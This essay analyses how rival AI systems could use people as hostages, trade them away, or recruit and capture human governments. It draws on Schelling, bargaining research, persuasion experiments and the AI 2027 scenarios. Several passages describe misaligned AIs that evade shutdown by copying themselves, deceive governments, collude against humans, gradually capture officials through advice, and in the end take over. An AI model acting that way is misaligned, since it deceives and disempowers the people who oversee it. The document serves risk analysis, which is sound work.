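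An AI that partly cares about people can make them a target. This complicates the hope that partly aligned AIs would band together to protect humanity, because each member of such a coalition would give its enemies a reason to threaten people. Full alignment would not remove the problem. Baumann points out in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that if an AI works out what people want in order to serve them, its enemies might extort it by doing what people want least, such as killing them.

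On the other hand, an AI that cares about people will also protect them. If B wanted the city's land anyway, the people living there are better off if A cares about them. A's concern does the most harm to people B would otherwise have ignored.

### Hostages in human wars

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this kind of threat in the 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Its first chapter, "The Diplomacy of Violence", distinguishes taking something by brute force from coercing someone into handing it over. Brute force works against weeds and floods, but coercion needs a victim who has something to lose, knows what the other side wants, and believes that giving in will prevent the harm. Schelling describes hostages as the purest form of the power to hurt.

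One of Schelling's examples comes from Herodotus. Hippias, the tyrant of Athens, was under siege on the Acropolis with plenty of food, and the besiegers would probably have gone home. Then they caught the defenders' children being smuggled out of the country, and the defenders agreed to leave the territory within five days to get them back. The children had no military value, and the besiegers could use them only because their parents loved them.

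Hostage-takers also have a reason to stop people from leaving. In 1847, American forces under General Winfield Scott shelled the Mexican port of Veracruz for two days. Foreign consuls asked for a truce so that women, children and neutrals could leave. Scott refused, counting on their presence to hasten the surrender. In Thompson's model, miners who can move to A's territory are safer from B. But B might close the road if it could gain more by holding the miners hostage than by skimming their zinc.

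In most earlier wars, an army had to defeat the enemy's army before it could do decisive harm to the enemy's population. Schelling argues that nuclear weapons changed this, because a state can now devastate an enemy's cities without first winning a battle. Missiles and engineered viruses would give B the same ability, so B could hold people deep inside A's territory hostage without capturing them.

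### Why A might believe a costly threat

If B poisons the water after A has refused, B gains nothing in that dispute and loses 1, so A might expect B to back down. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* describes several ways to make such a threat believable. An army can burn the bridge behind it, so it has to fight if the enemy advances. A government can announce that its response will be automatic, as Khrushchev did in 1959 when he told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that Soviet rockets would fly if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin. A reputation for fanaticism also helps. In Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, the police leave a bomb-maker alone because he carries explosives and they believe he would blow himself up.

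Schelling doubted that a responsible government could use such methods much, since its enemies would expect it to reconsider at the last moment. An AI might find them easier to use. For example, B could build a machine that poisons the water unless it receives a signal that the mine has changed hands, and then let A inspect the machine's code. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that such openness could make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive.

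B might also carry out a threat for the sake of its reputation. Suppose poisoning the water would make A 20 percentage points more likely to give way in a later dispute over another mine worth 6. B's expected gain would be 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, which is more than it would lose by poisoning the water.

Schelling notes that a threat is most successful when nobody has to carry it out, but B can profit even from threats that usually fail. Suppose B makes ten threats of this kind and is bound to carry out each one that A refuses. If A gives way twice, B gains 12 from the two mines and loses 8 by carrying out the other threats, which leaves eight cities without water and B 4 ahead. With these numbers, B profits whenever A gives way more than one time in seven.

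A and B could also make clashing commitments, as in the earlier example of weapons programmed to fire. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk considers a delay between when an AI locks in a policy and when its rival can verify it. During that delay, A might bind itself never to give in while B was switching on its machine, and the city would suffer for the mistake.

### A hostage is worth keeping alive

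An optimist could reply that B gains nothing from dead hostages. Genghis Khan at first held that the defeated had to die for the victor's safety, but according to a historian whom Schelling cites, he later found captives more useful alive and made them march in front of his army. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, applied similar reasoning to nuclear war in 1962 when he proposed attacking Soviet forces and sparing Soviet cities. Schelling explains that continuing to threaten the cities would depend on "their not being destroyed yet". In a later passage of the book, reproduced in Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026), he calls live cities assets and a means of influence over the enemy.

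If B thinks this way, it has a reason to keep the city's people alive and perhaps to feed them. They may fare better than they would under an AI that had no use for them. If A and B each cared about a different population, each could hold hostage the people the other cared about, and both might keep the peace. American and Soviet cities were in roughly this position during the Cold War, and they survived.

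However, B needs only enough hostages to get what it wants. If A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that B will act, B can win the mine by threatening people whom A values at just over 7.5 units in total. If A values each person at a hundred-thousandth of a unit, that is about 750,000 people. B might keep more people for later disputes, but it would have little reason to keep billions.

B might also kill some hostages to frighten A about the rest. Schelling interprets the atomic bombings of 1945 this way, arguing that the political target of the Hiroshima bomb was the survivors in Tokyo rather than the dead in Hiroshima. People are useful to B as hostages only while A exists, still cares about them and has something B wants.

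A might even consider erasing its concern for people so that B would stop threatening them. That could be the kindest choice available to A if B were interested in people only as hostages. But if B later wanted the city's land, A would no longer defend the city.

### Trading people away

An AI system can also trade away the people it protects without being threatened. Suppose system A protects a valley because it values the people there at 4, and system B would gain 6 by clearing the valley for factories. If B offers A computer chips worth 5 in exchange for the valley, each system gains 1 and the people lose everything. A would refuse offers worth less than 4, but that threshold does not depend on how much the people value their own lives.

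Human governments have made deals of this kind. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France agreed to let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia, and kept the Czechoslovak government out of the talks. At Yalta in 1945, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union listed German labour as a possible form of war reparations. The Western allies also agreed there to return Soviet citizens found in the areas they had liberated. They sent back about two million, some by force, partly because the Red Army had freed thousands of British and American prisoners whom the allies wanted home.

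Rivals can also use people to guarantee a promise. Schelling mentions that Caesar kept several hundred hostages from Gallic tribes he did not trust. A and B might solve a commitment problem in a similar way. In the earlier bargaining example, B feared that A would demand 80 units instead of 60 once A's chip plant was running. A could first put a city it valued at 25 within reach of B's weapons. If A then broke the deal and lost the city, it would have 80 − 25 = 55, less than the 60 it had promised to accept. The deal might then hold and prevent a war, but the city's people would be under threat from B's weapons for as long as the deal lasted.

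The people affected might have no say, like the tribe between two industrial nations. An AI that cared about what they wanted, and not only about keeping them alive, might consult them, but they could refuse the deal only if A was willing to give it up.

### Rebel groups and civilians

Civil wars offer some evidence about how armed rivals treat the people around them. *Competing for the Crown* (Wood and Kathman, 2015) studied monthly data on African conflicts from 1989 to 2010 and found that changes in competition between rebel groups, rather than the presence of several groups, led to spikes in attacks on civilians. Attacks rose when a new rival appeared and when rebel factions fought each other directly. Wood and Kathman argue that a newcomer threatens the existing groups' control of resources and reduces what each can expect from victory or a peace deal.

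Dorff et al. (2023), in *Network Competition and Civilian Targeting*, likewise connect violence against civilians with the struggle for territory and civilian support, and say the problem is especially acute where many parties are at war. But *Violent Competition and Terrorist Restraint*, which covers 290 organisations in civil wars between 1970 and 2018, argues that groups under attack from rivals come to depend more on civilians and so have more to lose from a backlash against brutality. As the fighting between groups becomes extreme, they make a smaller share of high-profile attacks on easy civilian targets.

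The two findings may be compatible, because a group can reduce its share of spectacular bombings while still killing villagers who feed its rival. But it is risky to draw a simple lesson for AIs from them. Rebels need food, information and recruits from the people around them, which gives them reasons both to terrorise civilians who help the other side and to hold back. An early AI that relied on human workers might face both pressures, while an AI with its own robots would face neither. It might still seize resources in a hurry when a new rival appeared.

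The rebels in these studies also mostly attacked civilians to control them or to take what they had, not to use them as hostages in Schelling's sense. B, by contrast, would attack the city because A cared about it. The studies' finding about timing applies best to AIs. A stable rivalry between A and B might be less dangerous for people than the months in which a third AI joined it.

### Refusing to give in

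The simplest defence is for A never to give in to threats. If B knows this, it expects to gain nothing from a threat and to lose 1 each time it carries one out, so it has no reason to make threats.

But refusing to give in to threats deters B only if B knows that A will refuse, and A must mean it even with a city at stake. If B has already switched on a machine that B cannot stop, A's refusal will not save the people. Baumann adds that a policy of refusing could provoke punishment, because systems that rely on threats want to discourage others from adopting it. They would aim the punishment at whatever A cares about, which here means people.

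It can also be hard to tell a threat from an offer. Suppose B runs the plant that cleans the city's water and says it will shut the plant down unless A pays. B could be extorting A or charging an ordinary price for its service. An AI that refused everything resembling a threat would turn down some deals that would help people, while one that was too trusting would pay extortionists.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, found in early tests that some language models tended never to give in to threats. Others gave in even to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, and strong models often gave in to these as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to rewrite the instructions before they could test anything else. The models tested are now more than two years old, so current ones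 may do better.

### Surrogate goals

A could instead give B something harmless to threaten. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it a surrogate goal the following year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. In Baumann's example, an agent decides to care strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across exists.

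Suppose A comes to value the absence of such a sphere at 10, as much as it values the city. B can now demand the mine by threatening to make one. If B also loses 1 by making the sphere, the threat works as well as before. A may still lose the mine, but if A refuses and B carries out the threat, B makes a large platinum sphere and nobody dies.

For this to work, B must believe that A really cares about the sphere, and must prefer threatening to make the sphere over threatening the city. A could encourage this preference by being slightly more willing to give in over the sphere. But the cost of making the sphere would change with the price of platinum, and Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, notes that each side may be unsure exactly how attractive each threat is to the other. B might also make both threats together to raise the stakes. Baumann therefore suggests a goal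 under which bigger spheres are worse for A, so that B could raise the stakes by threatening to make a bigger one.

A third AI, C, could make the plan fail. If C also cared about the city, B could use a single threat to the city's water to demand a mine from each of them. A threat involving A's sphere would put pressure only on A, so B might go back to threatening people. A and C could agree to dislike the same sphere, but then each might have to make concessions because of threats aimed mainly at the other.

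Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers wanted each model to give in to both threats equally often.

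Just telling the models about the surrogate goal worked poorly. Extra training on examples worked best, and a three-step method worked almost as well. In that method, one prompt detected a surrogate threat, another rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and a third asked the model to respond to the rewritten version. In 1,216 test situations where money might burn but no one had made a threat, the three-step method changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percent, compared with about 9 percent for the extra training. It was therefore less likely to make a model care too much about preventing money from burning.

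The experiment shows that a model can treat two threats alike when its only choices are to give in or refuse. No opponent chose which threat to make, so the experiment does not show whether B would leave the city alone. If A was already outside human control, its developers could not install the goal. A would have to choose to adopt it, which it might do to protect the people it cared about.

### Safe Pareto improvements

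Surrogate goals are a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change in how rivals bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as before, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* gives the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each country has a commission decide whether to send an army to demand the desert or to give way. If both send armies, they fight a devastating war.

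The countries could instead tell their commissions to send only an unarmed leader, but to treat a clash between two leaders as if it were as bad as the war. Each commission then has the same reasons to insist or give way as before, so it should make the same choice. If one side would have won the desert peacefully, it still does. If both insist, the two leaders quarrel in the desert and nobody is killed. The countries do not have to agree on a fair division, or even on who would probably have won.

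The instructions must be visible and binding, and each country's instructions must apply only if the other country gives matching ones. Otherwise, one country could send an army against an unarmed leader. Two AIs might meet these conditions if they could inspect each other's code and rule out hidden armies.

A safe improvement may also prevent only part of the harm. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes players who make symbolic moves first and then act on the result according to rules they agreed on in advance. In one example, each player loses 9 if neither swerves and they crash, and gains 3 if both swerve. Under the new rules, two symbolic refusals to swerve lead to a lottery between a real crash and both swerving, and each player loses an average of only 2. This average requires a crash probability of 5/12.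 If the crash stood for a war, people would still suffer one in about 42 percent of the cases where both players symbolically refused to swerve.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such improvements become much more common if the players can pay each other or make contracts with an outside party. But as with any settlement between A and B, the winner of a harmless contest over the desert could still evict the people who live there.

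The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. An AI might refuse to take part because its rival could demand more once failed negotiations had become harmless. The AIs could also insist on different improvements and then have to bargain over which to use. And an early AI, or the people supervising it, might lock in a crude commitment that ruled out these improvements before anyone had considered them.

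### Training AIs against spite

Developers could also try to keep AIs from becoming spiteful. If B counted A's losses as half a gain, as in the earlier example, poisoning the city's water would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to B, even if it got nothing else. B could accept the mine and poison the water anyway, so A would have no reason to hand the mine over. Schelling similarly argues that human enemies have nothing to bargain over if one side's greatest pleasure is the other's pain, so they just hurt each other.

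Developers could reduce this danger by not rewarding AIs for beating one another during training. This might work even if developers failed to give an AI the goal they intended, because they could stop rewarding it for harming its rivals without knowing what those rivals valued. But an AI that seemed free of spite in training might behave differently in a war, where its developers could never have tested it.

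B can threaten the city without being spiteful. In the original example, B made the threat only because the mine was worth 6 and the poison cost 1.

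## Human groups recruited or captured by rival AIs

A and B might want people to cooperate with them as soldiers, engineers, officials or voters, although B can hold a city hostage without any help from its residents. Each AI could win over different countries, companies and movements, and people could end up fighting one another on behalf of AIs that don't care about any of them.

### Why an AI might want people on its side

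An AI with few robots would need people to build and guard its power stations as well as repair its machines.

People also hold legal authority that others obey out of habit. A finance minister can release money, a general can move troops, and a planning office can approve a data centre. If A sent the same orders itself, staff might ignore them or call the police. If A wins over the minister, it gains the cooperation of thousands of civil servants who have never dealt with it.

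Human help is especially valuable to an AI that fears a rival will move first, as Cortés feared that another Spaniard would conquer Mexico before he did. Suppose an AI called A could seize some lightly guarded data centres today. That would start a war with people, which A has a 10 percent chance of winning. In a year its chance would be 40 percent, but a rival AI, B, has a 50 percent chance of seizing the data centres by then, which would leave A with no chance of winning. Waiting therefore gives A a 20 percent chance overall, so it waits.

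Now suppose that a country's army offers to join A. This raises A's chance of winning to 30 percent today and 50 percent in a year. Waiting would give A only a 0.5 × 50 = 25 percent chance, so it attacks at once. Because of the offer, everyone else loses a year in which they might have noticed the danger.

An AI that needs human help might also be crueller than one that doesn't. A superintelligence that could easily overpower everyone would gain little by frightening them, but an AI that was unsure of winning might destroy one town to make the next one change sides.

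### Alliance and capture

In an alliance, a group works with an AI because it judges that the deal serves its members, and it can leave if that changes. A captured group is a state, firm or movement whose decisions in practice serve an AI's goals rather than those of the group's members. Its leaders may still have the legal power to end the arrangement, but they no longer judge for themselves whether to do so, often because the AI supplies the information they would rely on.

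Finland fought alongside Germany against the Soviet Union from 1941 but kept its own government and army. When its leaders concluded that Germany was losing, they signed an armistice with the Soviet Union in 1944 and drove German troops out of Lapland. Finland's relationship with Germany was an alliance because Finland could still judge its own interest and act on it.

An organisation can lose some of its judgement without anyone threatening it. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Boeing did not fully explain a new flight-control system to the agency, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Foreign regulators, journalists and Congress helped correct the agency's mistakes because they had other sources of information. If all of them had relied on the same AI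 for advice, they might have missed the problem too.

A government that suspected its AI of harming it could investigate by means the AI did not control, unless the AI had already captured the government and officials relied on the AI to judge whether the suspicion was reasonable.

### How a group could lose its judgement

Relying on an AI for advice can be sensible at every step. Suppose A gives a government 100 pieces of advice. Ninety-five of them each bring a gain of 1, and each of the other five causes a loss of 3 by quietly moving power to A. The total gain is 95 − 15 = 80. If the government's own staff would have achieved only 50, ministers who judge A by its results will keep consulting it, until the five harmful decisions have moved more power to A than they can take back.

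Governments would find it hard to stop relying on an AI for defence. If an AI ran a country's air defences and a neighbour could attack within a week, ministers could not easily switch it off for the six months they would need to build a replacement. They might keep using it even after they stopped trusting it.

An AI can sometimes buy a group's resources cheaply because it does not have to pay every member. If a valley is worth 100 to its inhabitants, and an AI pays 5 to the official who can sell it, the official gains and the inhabitants lose. An AI can also gain a group's support without paying anyone if the group fears a rival group's AI. For example, a government might accept an AI it distrusts because it distrusts a neighboring country's AI more.

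*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (Veld, 2026), a fictional scenario written with forecasters at the AI Futures Project, describes a misaligned AI, Agent-4, that combines these methods with persuasion. After the US government orders its shutdown, Agent-4 spreads copies of itself online and contacts leaders in several dozen countries. It claims that the Americans shut it down because it refused to serve their dominance, and promises that any country can switch it off at will. It offers the leaders technology that would help their countries keep up with the United States, and tells the more corruptible ones that they could profit personally.

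The United States responds by offering 15 percent of its AI computing power to governments that accept inspections. Many agree, but more than a dozen, including India, Brazil and Russia, think this would leave them dependent on the Americans. These holdouts start using Agent-4 for minor tasks. It secretly helps hackers and criminal gangs, then helps some of these governments fight crime. As war begins to seem likely, many of them put Agent-4 in charge of aiming drones and missiles.

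Veld invented these events, so they are not evidence that governments would behave this way. But the story plausibly describes how an alliance could become capture without anyone deciding to surrender. Each government comes to depend on an AI it cannot inspect while trying to avoid dependence on a foreign power.

### How captured groups could block joint action

People could still protect themselves if the groups acted together. Suppose one country relies on A and another on B, and each could switch its AI off. If both do, each country gets 10. If neither does, each gets 4. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 6.

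As in Goldstein's game of limited war, each government should switch off its AI only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. An AI can therefore keep itself running by convincing its government's ministers that the other country will probably cheat, even if the government is not devoted to it.

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, analyse how division weakens a larger movement. In their model, a movement that wants to stop AI from replacing people fights a series of battles against one that wants the replacement to continue. Let m be the number of camps in the resisting movement, n the number of parts on the other side, and s the other side's total strength divided by the resisters' strength. Each camp fights alone, so the resisters win a given battle with probability

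p = 1 / (1 + sm/n)

They win the whole conflict once they are n battles ahead, and lose it once they are m battles behind. If x = sm/n, their chance of winning overall is

q = (1 − x^m) / (1 − x^(m+n))

or m / (m + n) when x is exactly 1. Suppose the other side has two parts and is twice as strong as the resisters.

| Camps among the resisters | Chance of winning one battle | Chance of winning the conflict |
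|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 6% |

In this model, division can help resisters against a weak opponent. If the opponent were only half as strong as the resisters, a movement split into two camps would win 80 percent of the time and a united one 76 percent, because a divided movement can survive more defeats. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best against a sufficiently strong opponent.

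They then ask whether the camps would agree to unite. Uniting costs each member something now, and any member can veto it. In the example, merging two camps into one raises the chance of winning from 20 to 33 percent. A member gains by agreeing only if victory is worth at least 7.5 times the cost of uniting. Park and Tegmark give five reasons why a member might refuse:

- Myopia: the member cares too little about the future benefits of winning.
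- Naivety: the member underestimates the harm of losing, compared with the cost of helping now.
- Collaborationism: the member expects to gain if the other side wins.
- Defeatism: the member thinks the other side is so strong that unity would make no difference. If s were 20, uniting would raise the chance of winning only from 0.2 to 0.9 percent.
- Complacency: the member thinks the other side is so weak that victory is certain anyway.

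An AI that advises a government could persuade it not to resist. One AI might tell the ministers it advises that resistance is hopeless, while a rival tells another government's ministers that they have nothing to fear. If human groups can unite only when all of them agree, a single captured group can block unity.

Park and Tegmark's camps are human factions, not groups captured by rival AIs. They include artists who are already losing work and people in other jobs who may lose it later. One of their historical examples is Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter charity created by packaging companies and their associates. Its advertisements blamed individuals for litter and divided environmentalists who wanted to clean it up from those who wanted less packaging. Park and Tegmark also quote statements by AI executives that could encourage each of the five beliefs, but they accept that the statements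 don't prove an intention to divide anyone.

The veto is a strong assumption, because many agreements go ahead without everybody. About two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, and the rest of the world joined later. A ban on a dangerous AI might need every country to join from the start, since a single country with enough chips could keep the AI running.

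### The AI 2027 scenario

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) has two endings. In one, the race between the United States and China continues, and leaders on both sides trust misaligned AIs. An American company builds one of these AIs, called Agent-5, in late 2027. Senior officials soon talk to it for hours a day and come to rely on it as both a work tool and a close friend.

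China has fallen three months behind and offers large concessions in return for a pause. Most Americans favour talks, but the company's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the race continues.

In 2028, Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and Chinese AIs make the same argument to Beijing about the US. Both countries build more weapons and give their AIs control over vast new factories. The leading Chinese AI recognises that Agent-5 is doing what it would do in its place. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other against people.

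In 2029 the two governments agree to end the arms build-up and replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. They believe its goal is for both countries to flourish, but its real goal is a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned AIs. People live in luxury until mid-2030, when Consensus-1 kills nearly all of them with biological weapons to use their land for factories.

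In *AI 2027*, the AIs first use each country's fear of the other to obtain weapons and factories, and then use the wish for peace to merge. Agent-5 succeeds through lobbying and office politics, and most of its advice is extremely useful. This makes its capture of human groups more believable than it would be if Agent-5 could talk anybody into anything.

The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but what happens at each step was still chosen. It could as easily have shown American and Chinese officials sharing what they knew, or one AI exposing the other to win favour with its own government.

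In Veld's variation, which ends better for some people, an American company builds an aligned AI, and Agent-4 and its Chinese ally estimate that they have only a 10 percent chance of taking over. They bargain with the aligned AI, which reports the talks to the White House. The misaligned AIs agree to leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of space. They tell their own governments only about an arms treaty, and China's rulers realise too late that the AIs have betrayed them. The groups that rely on misaligned AIs are useful for making threats but have no say in the settlement.

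Kokotajlo's median estimate for advanced AI later moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2029 that August, and to December 2030 by January 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's forecasts slightly and estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

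That update also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects into a single national effort, which the scenario had expected by mid-2026. This matters because the Chinese leadership in the scenario depends on one AI. Leaders who consulted several competing AIs might catch one of them lying, though the AIs could also collude.

### Experiments on persuasion

Researchers have tested persuasion much more thoroughly than the other routes to capture. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Models instructed simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while those instructed to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6.

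A small model given extra help in choosing persuasive replies was as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model, so an AI might need little computing power to recruit supporters. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than 1 point to its persuasive effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found, in an experiment with 12,988 participants, that chatbots moved views by 0.203 on its scale, compared with 0.135 for a video of a human advocate. Some of that difference may come from the format, because a conversation has advantages over a video of less than a minute, whoever is speaking.

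*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AIs and people more fairly by having both persuade through the same kind of text chat. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included world debating champions and professional fundraisers, with cash prizes for the best.

| Persuader | Average change in attitude, in points out of 100 |
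|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it delivers. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. People could also hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims. If A and B told their followers different falsehoods, both groups might fail to notice.

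A single conversation has little lasting effect. At follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Consulting an AI every day might influence an official much more strongly, but these experiments did not measure that.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which had 14,779 participants, conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 points in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the methods that changed the most minds were not the ones that won the most signatures. An AI building a movement might therefore do best by finding sympathisers.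 However, signing a petition takes only a minute, so these results may not apply to actions that could get someone killed, such as joining a militia.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before a conversation with an AI gave people some protection against political persuasion. A captured government would probably not issue such a warning about its own AI, but its rivals might.

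In all of these experiments, people instructed the models to argue for a position. None shows a misaligned AI capturing a group, and I know of no such case in the real world.

### Attachment to a model

Users who have become attached to a model may be reluctant to leave it. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and the company within days restored the model for paying customers.

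OpenAI still withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Its users had only delayed the decision, and nothing suggests that the model organised their protest. Their reaction is also weak evidence of how attached a cabinet or an army would become to an AI. An AI that ran a country's defences could be hard to remove even if everybody disliked it.

### Promises to keep people in charge

The American and Chinese governments both say they want people to stay in control of AI. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks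 included this agreement. China's official account called more broadly for AI to remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese account named no specific limits on military systems.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Even full compliance might not prevent capture, because an officer can approve every strike an AI recommends. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions in 2028, and officials almost always grant it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war.

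Bessent also argued that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This is an ordinary national security argument and may be correct, but it gives a government a reason to keep using an AI that it does not fully trust.

### Is this just politics?

Matthew Barnett, who argued for giving AIs legal freedom, predicts in an online exchange that AIs will fight one another with people on both sides. Barnett doubts that misalignment is the right way to describe such a conflict. Human groups already have different values, Barnett argues, and AIs would be more agents with differing values. On this view, wars happen mainly because the institutions that keep the peace break down, since agents with different goals can live together under law and people can fight terrible wars without any AI.

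The other participant gives the example of an AI that escapes from OpenAI's servers and joins North Korea. The AI would not have escaped if OpenAI had known how to give it the goals OpenAI wanted. Ending every human conflict would also solve the problem, since the AI's makers would have no enemies for it to join, but this might be much harder.

Barnett answers that an AI aligned with North Korea is not misaligned in any absolute sense, since North Korea would have the same complaint about an AI aligned with the United States. The other participant accepts that the problem could have a political solution as well as a technical one, but says the escape was still a technical failure because OpenAI had not wanted it.

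Barnett is right that many conflicts of this kind would be ordinary politics. If two governments each had an AI that served them faithfully, better alignment would not settle their border dispute. Barnett's objection is weaker when an AI joins a government only because it needs computers. An AI can ally with North Korea without sharing its goals, and it may abandon the alliance once it has enough computers of its own.

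An AI might abandon its human allies after reaching a deal with a rival, as human patrons have done. In the early 1970s, Iran and the United States helped Kurdish rebels in Iraq to weaken the Iraqi government. In March 1975, Iran and Iraq settled a border dispute, Iran cut off its aid, and the rebellion collapsed within weeks. But Iran's government at least had some Iranians' interests in mind. A similar deal between two rival AIs might serve none of the people in either camp. Good institutions could still help by making it harder for an AI to gain control of an army or by keeping contact open between the two sides.

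### When people have bargaining power

People can bargain with an AI while they are hard to replace and free to refuse, as Tlaxcala could with the Spanish in 1520. Suppose a city's engineers could do work worth 10 to one AI, A, or 8 to its rival, B. While the AIs compete for them, the engineers can demand at least 8 from A, because B would pay up to 8. If A and B agree not to bid against each other, A can offer only slightly more than the engineers would have without a deal. If they would have 1 without a deal, they lose most of their pay, although their work is worth as much as before.

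Division among people has the same effect. If A needs six teams of engineers and ten are available, A can threaten to replace any team that asks for too much, so the teams can drive up the price only by bargaining together. In the exchange with Barnett, the other participant asks to what extent human groups would form such a cartel instead of allying with different AIs, and thinks existing conflicts make a complete cartel much less likely.

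Robots would eventually end most of this power. Park and Tegmark expect that people who became economically useless would also lose social and political influence. Legal authority might outlast the need for human labour, because an AI could still want a government's permission to build while other people were strong enough to resist. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 obtains permission to expand into the remaining human areas even though it could overpower everyone. The officials who grant permission are already captured, so they ask for nothing that could protect them.

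A captured group can therefore lose its bargaining power even while the AI still depends on the group. Its engineers could shut down the power station, but they would first have to suspect they had a reason to.

A group that still has its own judgement might ask the AI for payment later, when the AI is richer. The AI might pay to protect its reputation while it still needed other groups, but after that the group would face a commitment problem, because it would have no way to make the AI keep the deal. The group would do better to demand something it can keep and use, such as its own weapons or physical control of the AI's power supply, before the AI has the robots to take it back.
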